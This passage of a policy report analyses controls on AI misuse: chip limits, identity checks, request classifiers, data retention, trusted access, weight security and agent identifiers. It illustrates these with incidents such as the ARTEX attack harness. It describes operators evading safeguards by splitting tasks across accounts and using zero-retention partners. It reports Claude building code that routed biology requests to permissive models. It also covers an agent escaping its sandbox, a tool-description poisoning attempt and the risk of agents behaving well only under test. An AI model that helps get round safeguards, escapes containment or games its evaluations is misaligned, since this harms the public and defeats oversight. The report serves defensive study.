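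Sastry and colleagues describe several ways to build such restrictions into chips or the systems around them.

One control is to limit how fast large groups of chips can exchange data. When thousands of chips train a model together, they must constantly combine their results, and slow connections leave them idle. A chipmaker could allow fast connections within small groups and restrict those between groups, so that buyers could use the chips for modest jobs but not for frontier training.

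A bandwidth limit would hardly affect agents. The planning agents in one Vapor Panda intrusion read 1.4 billion tokens, or about 5.6 gigabytes of text at four bytes per token. An ordinary 100-megabit home connection could carry that in less than eight minutes, and the agents had much longer. Running V4 Pro, a very large model, requires more bandwidth because it needs three servers with fast connections between them. A strict enough limit could restrict operators to smaller models, but it would also restrict every legitimate user of those chips.

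Chips could also report their workloads without exposing the owner's data. A report might show how many operations a group of chips had performed and whether the pattern looked like training, which could reveal an undeclared training run. It would probably not identify an intrusion campaign, because a hacker's agents and a programmer's agents can run the same model and perform the same kind of arithmetic. They differ in the text they process, which the report would not reveal.

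Remote enforcement would have a more direct effect. A chip might need a new digital permit every few weeks and slow down or stop without one. If investigators identified the chips used in a campaign, the issuing authority could refuse to renew their permits. Large training runs might also need permission from several parties, so that no company or government could start one alone.

Permits would not help with chips already in use, which have no mechanism to check for permits. Whoever controlled the permits could also shut down hospitals and businesses, and so might anyone who stole the signing keys. Sastry and colleagues warn that compute controls can concentrate power, leak commercial secrets and encourage countries to develop their own chips. In 2024 they judged that some ideas for governing compute were in pilot trials while others still needed fundamental research. The Chip Security Act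 would only have the Commerce Department study additional safeguards of this kind.

### Where chips still limit an operator

A campaign of 200 intrusions needs little compute, but the amount needed grows with the number of agents and how much they read. The estimates below use the same assumptions as before. The surveillance rows assume that an agency's agents read 10,000 tokens a day about each phone or person.

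| Operation | H100s needed with V4 Flash | H100s needed with V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Planning 200 intrusions in 11 days | 19 | 72 |
| Planning 10,000 intrusions in 11 days | 960 | 3,600 |
| Reading about 25 million phones every day | 190 | 710 |
| Reading about 1.4 billion people every day | 10,500 | 40,000 |

These figures cover only the reading. Agents that also wrote reports or followed up on suspicious messages would need more.

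Mali's Lakana 360 platform covers about as many phones as the third row lists. The chips would cost about $6 million for V4 Flash and $22 million for V4 Pro at the prices the Chinese universities paid. A small state could afford this, but the purchase would be conspicuous and the state would have to find somewhere to install the machines. Planning 10,000 intrusions in 11 days would take more chips than the remote-access rule's threshold allows, even with V4 Flash. Controls on compute are therefore more useful against mass operations than against carefully chosen ones.

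Controls on computing power are least useful against the largest states, which already have the chips. The 40,000 chips in the bottom row are only 6% of the capacity that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Still, chips being used to read private messages can't be used to train new models, so a shortage forces a government to choose between the two uses.

Compute controls also affect who can train the best models. This matters for misuse everywhere because Chinese companies train the open-weight models that many attackers now download. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad make up about a fifth of China's AI compute and a third of what it can use for frontier training, or roughly 1.2 million H100s. Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost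 half of China's AI compute.

According to ChinaTalk's model, every ten percentage points of rented compute that the new rule actually removes would delay China's frontier compute by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028. The rule would have to remove a little over half of rented compute to cause the six-month delay in the article's title. If Chinese models also fell six months further behind, the ratio between the lengths of cyber tasks that the newest closed models and open models can handle would be about 2.4 times what it would otherwise be, based on AISI's estimate that task length doubles every 4.7 months.

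That is probably an upper estimate. ChinaTalk expects the gap in ability to be narrower than the gap in compute, since Chinese developers can learn from earlier models, distil closed ones or use stolen weights. It also asks whether a shortage of chips will encourage more theft. But a developer that steals a model still needs chips to serve it to many users, and the rule's threshold is low enough to affect large inference services as well as training.

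### Who reaches new abilities first

If AI keeps getting cheaper, any fixed limit on compute will restrict less and less. Better chips and better algorithms both let a developer train a more capable model for the same money. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown distinguish two consequences. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach an existing level of capability. The performance effect is that everyone, including the developers who already spend the most, can get more from a given budget.

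Suppose that one developer spends $1 billion on a training run, another can spend only $10 million, and efficiency improves fourfold every year:

years to catch up = log(leader's spending ÷ follower's spending) ÷ log(yearly efficiency gain)

The smaller developer could train a model as good as the leader's after about 3.3 years (log(100) ÷ log(4)). By then, another $1 billion would buy the leader the equivalent of 100 times its original compute, and it would probably have found abilities that the smaller developer still lacked. Efficiency gains therefore make existing abilities widely available, but the developers with the most compute tend to reach new ones first.

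A government can therefore learn about dangerous abilities early by watching a few large developers, and use the time before others catch up to prepare defences. A threshold on training compute is much better suited to this than to finding agent campaigns. The threshold would have to rise as frontier training grew, or it would eventually include developers whose models had no new abilities.

The leader's advantage matters less for tasks that an older model already does well enough, such as writing political posts, than for breaking into computer systems, where defenders keep fixing weaknesses.

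The 3.3 years in the example apply only if the smaller developer has to train its own model. In practice, it can download one that is only months behind, because some companies with plenty of compute give their models away. Limits on chips may delay such a company's next model, but they don't restrict who uses it after release. The time available to prepare therefore depends as much on whether developers release their models as on the cost of training.

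## Controls on access to models

A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can decide who uses it, what they may ask of it and how long to keep records of their requests. These controls apply to every customer, including one whose campaign is too small to fall under any chip rule. But each control blocks only some of the ways the actor could get access to a model.

| Control | What the developer does | Route it makes harder | What it leaves open |
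|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and region checks | Verifies who and where the customer is | False accounts, relays | Stolen keys, open-weight models |
| Request classifiers | Blocks or redirects dangerous requests | Harmful requests through any account, including one with a stolen key | Requests that look harmless; other models |
| Retention and account review | Stores requests and examines them together | Long campaigns through one account or several linked ones | Customers exempt from retention; unlinked accounts |
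| Trusted access | Reserves the riskiest abilities for vetted users | Use of those abilities by unknown customers | A vetted user who is dishonest or hacked |
| Weight security | Protects the model's parameters from theft | Stolen weights | Every route that needs no theft |
| Release decisions | Withholds, delays or alters an open-weight model | Free download of the newest abilities | Models already released |

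### Identity and region checks

A region check compares a customer's apparent location with the list of countries the developer serves. It places no burden on honest customers in those countries. But customers can easily disguise their location, and operators in several of Anthropic's cases did so.

Anthropic verifies the identity of some Claude users, such as those who want certain capabilities or whose accounts show signs of resale. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, a contractor, Persona, requires an original government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and the process usually takes under five minutes. In June 2026, an Anthropic engineer described the users who are asked for verification as a small subset, according to Gizmodo. Techzine reported that the policy at the time exempted business customers, including those who connect their own software to Claude, as the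 operator of a large harness would.

If Anthropic had required identification for each of the 5,380 accounts that Moonshot used, the checks would have taken about 450 hours, and Moonshot would have needed 5,380 people with genuine documents. If each person had charged $20, Moonshot would have paid about $108,000, which an AI company can easily afford. An OC2 operator with $10,000 could buy at most 500 such accounts, which is still far more than one intrusion needs. Identity checks therefore hinder relays and distillation campaigns most, because these use up accounts quickly.

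An identity check proves only that the document's owner took part once. Anthropic found that GTG-50020, a criminal group that attacked AI companies, was stockpiling verified accounts on financial exchanges and online marketplaces. The group also deceived real people into completing identity checks and then took over their verified sessions. It could try the same deception on an AI developer's customers.

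Neither kind of check was ready when the American government tried to restrict access by nationality. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the White House barred all foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. Techzine reports that Anthropic had no immediate way to verify its users, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries. The government later lifted the restrictions on Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access for a set of American organisations.

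In this case, the lack of verification did more harm than the burden on legitimate users that critics object to. With a working check, Anthropic could have continued to serve its American customers. The check would not have helped a hospital's security team in Kenya or Portugal, which would have lost the model either way.

### Why a classifier cannot settle dual-use requests

Anthropic uses classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, to decide how to handle requests to its strongest public model, Fable. Ordinary requests go to Fable. Anthropic blocks requests for plainly prohibited work, such as developing ransomware, as Guru and colleagues describe. Many requests in between, including much security testing and biological research, go to one of the company's weaker Opus models. Because the classification depends on the request and not on who sends it, these controls also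 apply to someone using a stolen key.

There is some evidence that access controls work. Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cyber abilities, and the biology researcher whose requests the classifiers blocked ended up using Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic estimates that these models helped the researcher much less than its better models would have. For Fable 5.1, released in September, neither the company nor its outside testers found a way round the cyber safeguards that they rated critical, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

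Anthropic also found no misuse of Fable or Mythos apart from one distillation case. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because Fable, released in June, was public for less than three of the nine months that Anthropic's September report covers, and Anthropic withdrew it for part of that time.

Classifiers also block harmless work. At launch, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reported that the company had tuned its classifiers conservatively and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions. By September, Anthropic had cut interventions by the cyber classifiers by about 60% and false alarms on elementary biology and medical questions by 85%. Part of the reduction in cyber interventions came from a policy change that now lets Fable look for flaws in software but not write attacks that exploit them. An attacker can therefore use Fable to find a flaw and another model to write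 the attack.

Better engineering can reduce false alarms, but it can't remove the difficulty with dual-use requests, which defenders and attackers both have reason to send. In the language of probability:

odds that the sender is an attacker = odds before the request × (how often attackers send it ÷ how often defenders send it)

Suppose that one in every 1,000 people who ask a model to find flaws in a program is an attacker and the rest are defenders. If both groups send the same words equally often, the wording of a request does not change the odds that its sender is an attacker. The developer can refuse everyone, which turns away 999 defenders to stop one attacker, or help everyone, including the attacker. A better classifier would face the same choice, because the text does not contain the information needed to tell the two groups apart.

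Biology has the same problem. One relay customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a grant application to study how certain viruses resist the immune system, with a focus on weakening them. The results could be equally useful to someone trying to make a virus more dangerous, and the classifiers let the work through. Anthropic concludes from such cases that a classifier can't both allow the benefits of advanced biology and prevent the harms.

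### Splitting a task, and why developers keep records

Dividing a harmful project into small pieces makes it even harder for a classifier to detect. The Moscow procurement manager's requests for quotes and tender documents each looked like routine office work. The instructions for the fake dating personas resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception.

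The formula shows what the division hides. Suppose that a project takes ten requests and that attackers send each of them twice as often as defenders do. One request raises the odds from 1 to 999 to 2 to 999, a probability of about 0.2%. If the developer sees all ten together, and they are independent clues, the odds double ten times:

2¹⁰ to 999 = 1,024 to 999, or about 51%

An operator who sends each request from a different account keeps every account at 0.2%. Sending five requests per account raises the figure to only about 3%. In both cases, the developer has to discover that the accounts belong to the same operator before it can read the requests together.

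Developers therefore want to keep records. *AI Advisory*, published by the security vendor JetStream, quotes Anthropic's explanation that some misuse of its strongest models appears only in patterns across many requests. Since June 2026, Anthropic has by default kept prompts and answers from these models, including Fable, for at least 30 days. Safety software evaluates them as a group, and Anthropic can keep them longer for an investigation. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud service refuses requests to these models if the customer's settings forbid retention.

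A thirty-day retention period is short compared with a patient operator's campaign. If someone spreads the work evenly over six months, the records cover only about a sixth of it at any time, unless an early alert leads Anthropic to keep the rest.

Retention also means that an outside company holds the customer's secrets for a month. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* points out that the rule overrode Anthropic's agreements with business customers not to keep any of their data. Anthropic answered that it would not train models on the data and would log every time a person looked at it. Customers still objected, and Anthropic dropped the requirement in September (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*).

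Its replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage. Anthropic's software still monitors them, but by default the customer carries out any human review. This works well for an honest bank that wants to know if a thief is using its key. But if the customer is itself the operator, or a relay, the suspect would be reviewing the evidence. Anthropic can limit this risk by choosing carefully which companies may join. The system was still not available in November, and until it is, eligible customers can use the models with no retention.

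Operators have already used exemptions from data retention. One platform that sold life scientists covert access to American models ran its traffic through a service that kept no data. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the platform in May 2026, its users continued to reach Claude through partners that retained no data.

### What a ban achieves

The operator of that platform returned within days. Claude then wrote much of the code that routed sensitive biology requests to more permissive models, because the operator presented the routing as a fix for excessive refusals. The research that had first alerted Anthropic also continued, and Claude helped edit the written results.

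A ban costs the operator time, and how much depends on how quickly the developer finds the replacement account:

share of time without access = days to return ÷ (days to return + days until the next ban)

An operator who needs three days to return after a ban and then works unnoticed for 60 loses about 5% of their working time. If the developer finds each new account within three days, the operator loses at least half. Anthropic has not published its detection times, so an analyst can't calculate the real figure. The formula still shows that a developer gains more by recognising a returning operator quickly than by banning more accounts at the first attempt. Retained records help the developer do this because they show the operator's habits.

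Even a short interruption in access may ruin an operation with a deadline, such as one before an election, but it will have little effect on a research institute that has years to finish its work.

### Trusted access programmes

Developers can't tell who sent a dual-use request from its wording, so they have started asking users to identify themselves. In a trusted access programme, applicants explain who they are and what work they do, the developer checks this information, and approved users get a model with fewer restrictions. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the same model, but Fable's safeguards block or limit some work in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos lets vetted users do more of this work.

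Vetting lowers the odds that a user is an attacker, which a classifier can't do. For example, if those odds start at 1 in 1,000 and vetting admits 95% of defenders and 5% of attackers, they fall to about 1 in 19,000. These figures are invented, and a state that can create a convincing front company would be admitted more than 5% of the time.

Anthropic initially restricted access more tightly than OpenAI. It considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for wide release, and in April only about 40 organisations had access, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic later added about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a programme in February that included automated identity checks for individuals. Tarre's *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (2026) reports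 that the programme expanded in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The most thoroughly checked users could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained for security work. OpenAI began a limited preview of its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, in May.

Anthropic has since moved towards OpenAI's approach. On 6 October it divided its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that organisations with early access to Mythos would move into the Specialized Access tier. Biologists apply separately to the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the American government. Both programmes were taking applications in November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. These are company policies, so Anthropic can change them as quickly as it changed its rule on retention.

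Every new member is also a new target. If each organisation had a 2% chance per year of letting an intruder use its access, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such breach would be:

- with 40 members, 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%
- with 190 members, 1 − 0.98¹⁹⁰, or about 98%

According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic launched the limited release. Anthropic reports that criminals have tried to gain access through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted access programmes. Unauthorised access does less damage than theft of the weights because the model stays on the developer's servers. The developer can withdraw the access and, if it retains requests, see what was asked of the model.

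#### Who decides who is trusted

These programmes give a few companies a say in which defenders get the best tools. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) calls this a new centre of power in the industry. A security firm without access may lose customers to a competitor that has it. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, objects that people outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington have little influence over these choices, and that the public has hardly debated them.

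The June directive showed that giving the decision to a government would not remove the problem. When Mythos 5.1 was released in September, it was available only to American organisations, although Anthropic said it was working with the government to give others access. A utility in a small country could therefore face attackers who were using a good open-weight model while it waited for permission to use a better one.

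Developers can reduce this burden by selling what the model finds instead of access to the model. Anthropic's Claude Security product uses Mythos to scan a customer's software and suggest repairs, which a person then reviews. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also describes building the model into security tools that defenders already use. A small utility can benefit from these products without getting a general-purpose hacking tool, but it still depends on an American company and has no say in who else gets access. Published criteria and an independent appeals process would address more of RUSI's objection.

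RUSI also worries that attention to frontier models distracts from basic measures such as better authentication and resistance to phishing. The Vapor Panda case supports this concern. The group's agents got into a Greek government body with keys that had been stolen four years earlier and could have been replaced without AI.

### Protecting the weights

All the controls described so far depend on the developer's servers, so an actor that steals the model's weights escapes all of them. RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop operations in the matching tier (OC1 to OC5). SL3 should therefore stop a criminal group or an insider, but not a leading intelligence service.

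Attackers vary widely in capability. In one example from RAND (2024), an amateur has less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while one of the most capable states has more than an 80% chance. RAND recommended keeping all copies of the model's weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and watching for disloyal staff. It also recommended confidential computing, in which special hardware protects the weights even while the model runs, so that someone who controls the server can't simply copy them. RAND judged that developers could take all these measures within a year, though few had.

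On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments had placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or slightly below SL3. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. RAND said the newspaper seemed to be referring to research it did in August. Anthropic replied that RAND had worked without access to its systems, and that it discloses little about its security to avoid helping attackers.

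The rating is therefore an outsider's estimate, but Anthropic's own account supports it. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) reports that Anthropic admitted in its August risk report that its defences were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and advanced state hackers. The company added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, has backed giving independent evaluators access to companies' internal systems to test models and safeguards. Letting evaluators examine weight security as well would settle much of the disagreement.

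A rating near SL3 means that an OC4 operation, which is routine for the leading states, could probably steal a leading model. There is no public evidence that anyone has stolen either company's weights, but an analyst should still assume that a major intelligence service could get them if it wanted them enough.

Better protection slows the developer down. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* reports that Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks and moved dozens of staff to security work. Six weeks is nearly half of the 93 days by which the best open-weight model trailed in December. A developer that pauses alone could lose much of its lead, though a theft could eliminate it entirely at once.

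SL5 requires specialized infrastructure as well as extra staff. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a purpose-built facility with strictly separated systems and links that carry data in only one direction. Some of the work is beyond any single company. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) recommends that governments share classified intelligence with developers and help pay for measures that make no commercial sense. The paper discloses a conflict of interest, since several of its contributors work for a company that sells security testing to AI developers.

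### Deciding what to release

A developer of open-weight models gives up all these controls when it publishes the weights, so it has to take its precautions beforehand. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous model's 33%.

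Removing the material doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but erased only about a sixth of its improvement over its predecessor. A model that is good at programming can probably work out much of what it would have learned from that material. The difference between success rates of 81% and 90.5% hardly matters to an operator who can retry for a few dollars.

An operator can also restore some of the removed material by training the model further. Training V4 Flash on a billion more tokens would take about 54 chip-hours, or $160 at the rates used earlier. A larger model would cost more, and the operator would need suitable training data and an engineer who knew how to use it. A well-resourced actor has both, so removing the material protects better against amateurs than against well-resourced actors.

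Controls on closed models are useful for the months that open-weight models need to catch up, though sceptics say that open weights make all such controls pointless. Anthropic presents Project Glasswing as a way to use that time. When it expanded the programme, it predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*.

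Withholding open weights also disadvantages defenders in small countries, because open-weight models are the only capable models they can use without a foreign company's approval. A developer could keep most of the benefit of open weights by publishing them some time after the model launches. Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October and released the weights on 4 November. During those twelve days, it could still have banned customers, watched for misuse or cancelled the release of the weights.

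## Checks on deployed agents, and stopping an operation under way

Once a developer has published a model's weights, it cannot ban anyone from using them. Any further control has to act on the running agent or on the services it needs. Some proposals are rules, such as a duty to label agents or record what they do. A hostile operator will ignore such rules, just as it ignores the laws against breaking into computers. A rule can still hinder the operator if it binds somebody the operator depends on, so an analyst should check who else has to comply with each rule.

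| Rule | Who else has to comply | What a hostile operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Agents carry an identifier | Websites, banks and other services that turn away unlabelled agents | Pass the agent off as a person, or steal an identifier |
| The host logs the agent's actions and stops it on request | The developer or cloud company that runs the model | Run the model on its own machines |
| Nobody builds very capable long-term planning agents | Developers and owners of large computing facilities | Put an existing model in a better harness |
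| Sellers and banks check orders and accounts | DNA manufacturers, banks, cryptocurrency exchanges | Look for a laxer company, or do without one |
| A person approves dangerous industrial commands | Plant owners and equipment makers | Look for a plant without the check |

### Identifiers, logs and shutdown

Alan Chan, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, has worked out the first two rules in detail with various co-authors. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) covers identifiers that show an agent is involved, real-time monitoring of its actions, and logs for later investigation. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes an identifier for each running instance of a system, because two copies of one model can have different users, tools and instructions. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) describes the shared systems these measures would need, including ways to tie an agent to a legally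 responsible person, report incidents and undo an agent's actions.

In the earlier paper-buying example, the agent would show each supplier an identifier signed by the company that runs it. The identifier would list the shop the agent works for, its $600 spending limit, and its owner's telephone number, and the supplier's software would check the signature. If the agent tried to order 500 boxes, the supplier could refuse, call the owner, or ask the company running the agent to stop it.

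An identifier would have helped in a recent accident. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports that a security researcher was testing AI agents with ARTEX, the freely available attack harness, when an agent escaped its isolated test environment. It broke into an internal sales application at WorkOS, a software company, and took customer data, which the researcher later deleted. WorkOS admitted that it had been slow to notice the agent's requests. If the agent had had an identifier, WorkOS could have contacted the researcher as soon as it noticed them, and the researcher would have had no reason to hide the identifier.

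A criminal's agent would carry no identifier, or a stolen one. A missing identifier is a useful warning only if nearly all honest agents have one. Suppose that one agent in 1,000 is hostile and that hostile agents never carry one:

chance that an unlabelled agent is hostile = 1 ÷ (1 + 999 × share of honest agents without an identifier)

If there is one hostile agent without an identifier for every 1,000 honest agents, the chance that an unlabelled agent is hostile depends on how many honest agents also lack one. The chance is 0.2% if half of them do, 9% if one in 100 does, and 50% if only one in 1,000 does. A website that began refusing unlabelled agents early would therefore turn away almost only honest customers, so it has little reason to go first. A hostile agent can also use an ordinary browser and pass for a person, and then the website has to recognise it as an agent before it can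 use the missing identifier as evidence.

Who can log an agent's activity depends on who runs the model. A developer or cloud company can record what agents do on its own servers. Where people run agents themselves, *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests that suppliers of computing power and online services could provide some of the information. Each would see only part of the activity, since a bank sees the payments and a cloud company sees that a machine is busy. The paper also warns that detailed records threaten privacy and could concentrate power in the companies that hold them.

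A duty to shut down an agent on request has the same weakness, and the host also has to act quickly. Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026) describes an attack on a decoy. AWS, Amazon's cloud service, attributes the attack with moderate confidence to an autonomous agent. The attacker took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, or about one every eight seconds. A host with a day to answer complaints would have acted far too late. The same deadline could have interrupted Vapor Panda's 11-day campaign if somebody had found the host of its controller in the first few days.

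### How European and American rules reach agents

Most agents count as AI systems under the EU's AI Act, according to Gardhouse and colleagues, but most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product or is intended for one of eight listed areas, such as the administration of justice or access to education. High-risk systems must keep automatic logs and have human overseers who can stop them. Those duties now begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

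Because the list is based on intended use, an ordinary coding agent is not classed as high-risk even if a customer uses it to break into networks. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act focuses relatively little on malicious misuse. The code of practice for developers of general-purpose models is much more demanding and calls for extensive measures against misuse, but it is voluntary. It also applies to the developer, so it relies on the access controls already described and has no effect where they fail.

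The Act also assumes that regulators can tell where a system begins and ends and who is responsible for each part. ARTEX does not fit this assumption well. One person wrote the harness, various companies supply the models, others rent out the servers, and the operator supplies only the aim. When the developer withdrew the code, they said they opposed illegal use and bore no responsibility for it, according to The Standard's *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack*. Gardhouse and colleagues call this division of responsibility the many-hands problem and argue that occasional inspections will not be enough for systems that act on their own between inspections.

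In February 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation began an initiative on standards for agents, which includes work on their security and identity. The centre is part of NIST, the federal standards institute, whose standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, recommends giving agents as few permissions as possible, keeping audit logs and asking a person to confirm irreversible actions. It covers agents deployed for harmless purposes and explicitly excludes malicious actors who use agents to attack.

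Such guidance still bears on misuse, because attackers try to take over other people's agents. In August 2026 an intruder tried to load false tool descriptions onto one of AWS's decoys. An agent that trusted the descriptions would have sent its owner's credentials to an outside server, though Infobae reports that AWS saw no agent use the descriptions. Tight permissions would limit the damage from such an attack. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among AI security priorities, behind a national deterrence strategy and better sharing of incident reports. One of the paper's contributors co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents.

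### A proposed bar on long-term planning agents

In *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (*Science*, 2024), Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell proposed a much stricter rule, which would bar developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They define a long-term planning agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer one plan to another when it expects the first to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon.

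Cohen and colleagues start from reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a system by rewarding some results and not others. A system that plans far ahead to maximize its reward has an incentive to stop people from withholding it, and a sufficiently capable one might succeed. Cohen and colleagues doubt that tests could rule this out. An agent that can detect that it is in a secure test may behave well only until the test ends, and a test that gives the agent a real chance to escape human control is itself dangerous.

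Regulators could not safely measure the dangerous ability, so they would set a limit on the resources that might produce it, such as computing power. Developers would report the large models and other resources they held that could be turned into an agent with that ability, along with facts like the training objective and the model's behaviour in tests. A regulator could then intervene before anyone built the agent.

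Critics can fairly object that the definition's scope is unclear, because "long" and "sufficiently capable" have no natural cut-off and the planning may happen outside the model. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, built its prototype operating system with the help of a harness. If the bar applied only to the model, a developer could train on tasks of a few hours and leave the longer planning to the harness and the notes. If it applied to the model and harness together, regulators would have to assess every customer's harness, including those of many ordinary software companies.

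Regulators would have to keep lowering the resource limit, because with the fourfold yearly gain in efficiency assumed earlier, a developer could reach the same ability with a sixteenth of the computing power after two years. They would also lack a safe way to measure the ability they were trying to prevent. Supporters can reply that laws often have unclear boundaries and still catch the obvious cases, such as a company that sets out to train a frontier model on goals that take months.

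The proposal targets loss of control. It would affect misuse mainly by preventing the most capable agents from being built, so nobody could steal or download one. Vapor Panda's campaign did not need agents nearly that capable.

### Checks where somebody else can refuse

A third party that supplies something the operator needs can refuse to provide it, regardless of which model the operator uses. Companies that make DNA to order are the usual example. Before filling an order, a company that screens compares the requested sequence with a database of dangerous ones and checks who the customer is. A specialist reviews any match and can ask for more information or refuse the order. The check works equally well whether a scientist or an agent placed the order.

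Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, screen orders voluntarily. A 2024 American framework made federal research money conditional on buying from companies that screen, but an executive order in May 2025 called for officials to revise or replace it. Because screening is voluntary, a customer refused by one company can go to another that does not screen. Screening is most effective against an operator that cannot make its own DNA and has to buy it from outside suppliers.

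Banks and exchanges check customers in a similar way, and agents make it easy to apply to many of them. If each exchange refuses 95% of false applications, independently of the others, an operator who applies to 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one account (1 − 0.95²⁰). The exchanges could greatly lower that chance by telling one another whom they had refused, though honest people wrongly rejected by one exchange might then be shut out of all of them.

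Attackers are already trying to defeat these checks. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* reports that one of the ARTEX campaigns Amazon found used live deepfakes to target identity verification at cryptocurrency exchanges, but it gives no count of successful attempts. A different cryptocurrency campaign failed at the last step. Check Point found that its operator had set 292 objectives and then left the agents alone. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that the agents exchanged 400,791 messages and recorded 230 findings but earned the operator nothing. The agents sometimes mistook a successful reply from a server for a successful theft, so the failure is better evidence of the agents' limits than of the exchanges' defences.

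How well human approval protects industrial equipment depends on where the owner puts the check. If a plant's AI assistant needs an engineer's approval before it changes a temperature, that protects against the assistant's mistakes, but not against an intruder who has reached the controller directly. To stop the intruder, the controller or a separate safety device has to enforce the limit itself. For example, a shop's freezer could be built not to go above a set temperature until somebody in the shop turns a switch. The attackers who warmed the French shops' refrigerators would then probably have needed a person in each shop.

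Requests for approval also have to be rare. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users may click through requests without reading them, which creates an illusion of oversight. An engineer who had to approve 500 changes a day, at ten seconds each, would spend 83 minutes on them and soon stop reading them. If only the five changes outside the normal range needed approval, the engineer could spend five minutes on each and finish in 25 minutes.

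### Four layers of response

No set of checks will stop every operation before it starts. The March 2026 forecast of autonomous hackers therefore sorts countermeasures into four layers and presents them as unvalidated starting points. ARTEX is a partial test of them, because someone has now tried a version of each layer.

| Layer | Aim | Measures in the forecast | What people did about ARTEX |
|---|---|---|---|
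| Delay | Slow the spread of dangerous systems | Protecting weights, restricting access | The author withdrew the code |
| Defend | Leave attackers fewer weaknesses | Finding and repairing flaws automatically | Owners installed updates and replaced keys |
| Detect | Notice the agents and learn what they are doing | Sharing intelligence, setting decoys | Amazon's decoys caught agents; the FBI issued an alert |
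| Disrupt | Interrupt an operation under way | Cutting off computing power, money and networks | South Korean police opened an investigation |

### ARTEX after its withdrawal

The developer known as Autumn-27 published ARTEX on 26 July 2026 and withdrew it on 8 October, a day after CrowdStrike linked it to the attacks on South Korean financial institutions. The developer cited misuse and said there would be no further public versions or support. By then, GitHub users had made more than 12,000 copies (forks) of the project, according to Help Net Security. An attacker needs only one copy, and about 120 would have remained even if GitHub had deleted 99% of the forks that day.

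Vapor Panda began using ARTEX nine days after the withdrawal. By then, others had already started to build on the code. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft* describes an ARTEX fork that attackers ran on rented Alibaba Cloud servers to look for passwords and enter victims' cloud accounts.

Researchers have tried to count the installations. Check Point and the internet-scanning company Censys both published figures in early November, and Infosecurity Magazine reported the Censys figures. Later that month, the security company Arete gave a looser count in *Threat actor leverages AI to breach FortiGate devices*.

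| Source of the count | What it covers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Check Point | Systems that host ARTEX or once did | 2,557 |
| Check Point | Those that were live and open to the internet | 1,608 |
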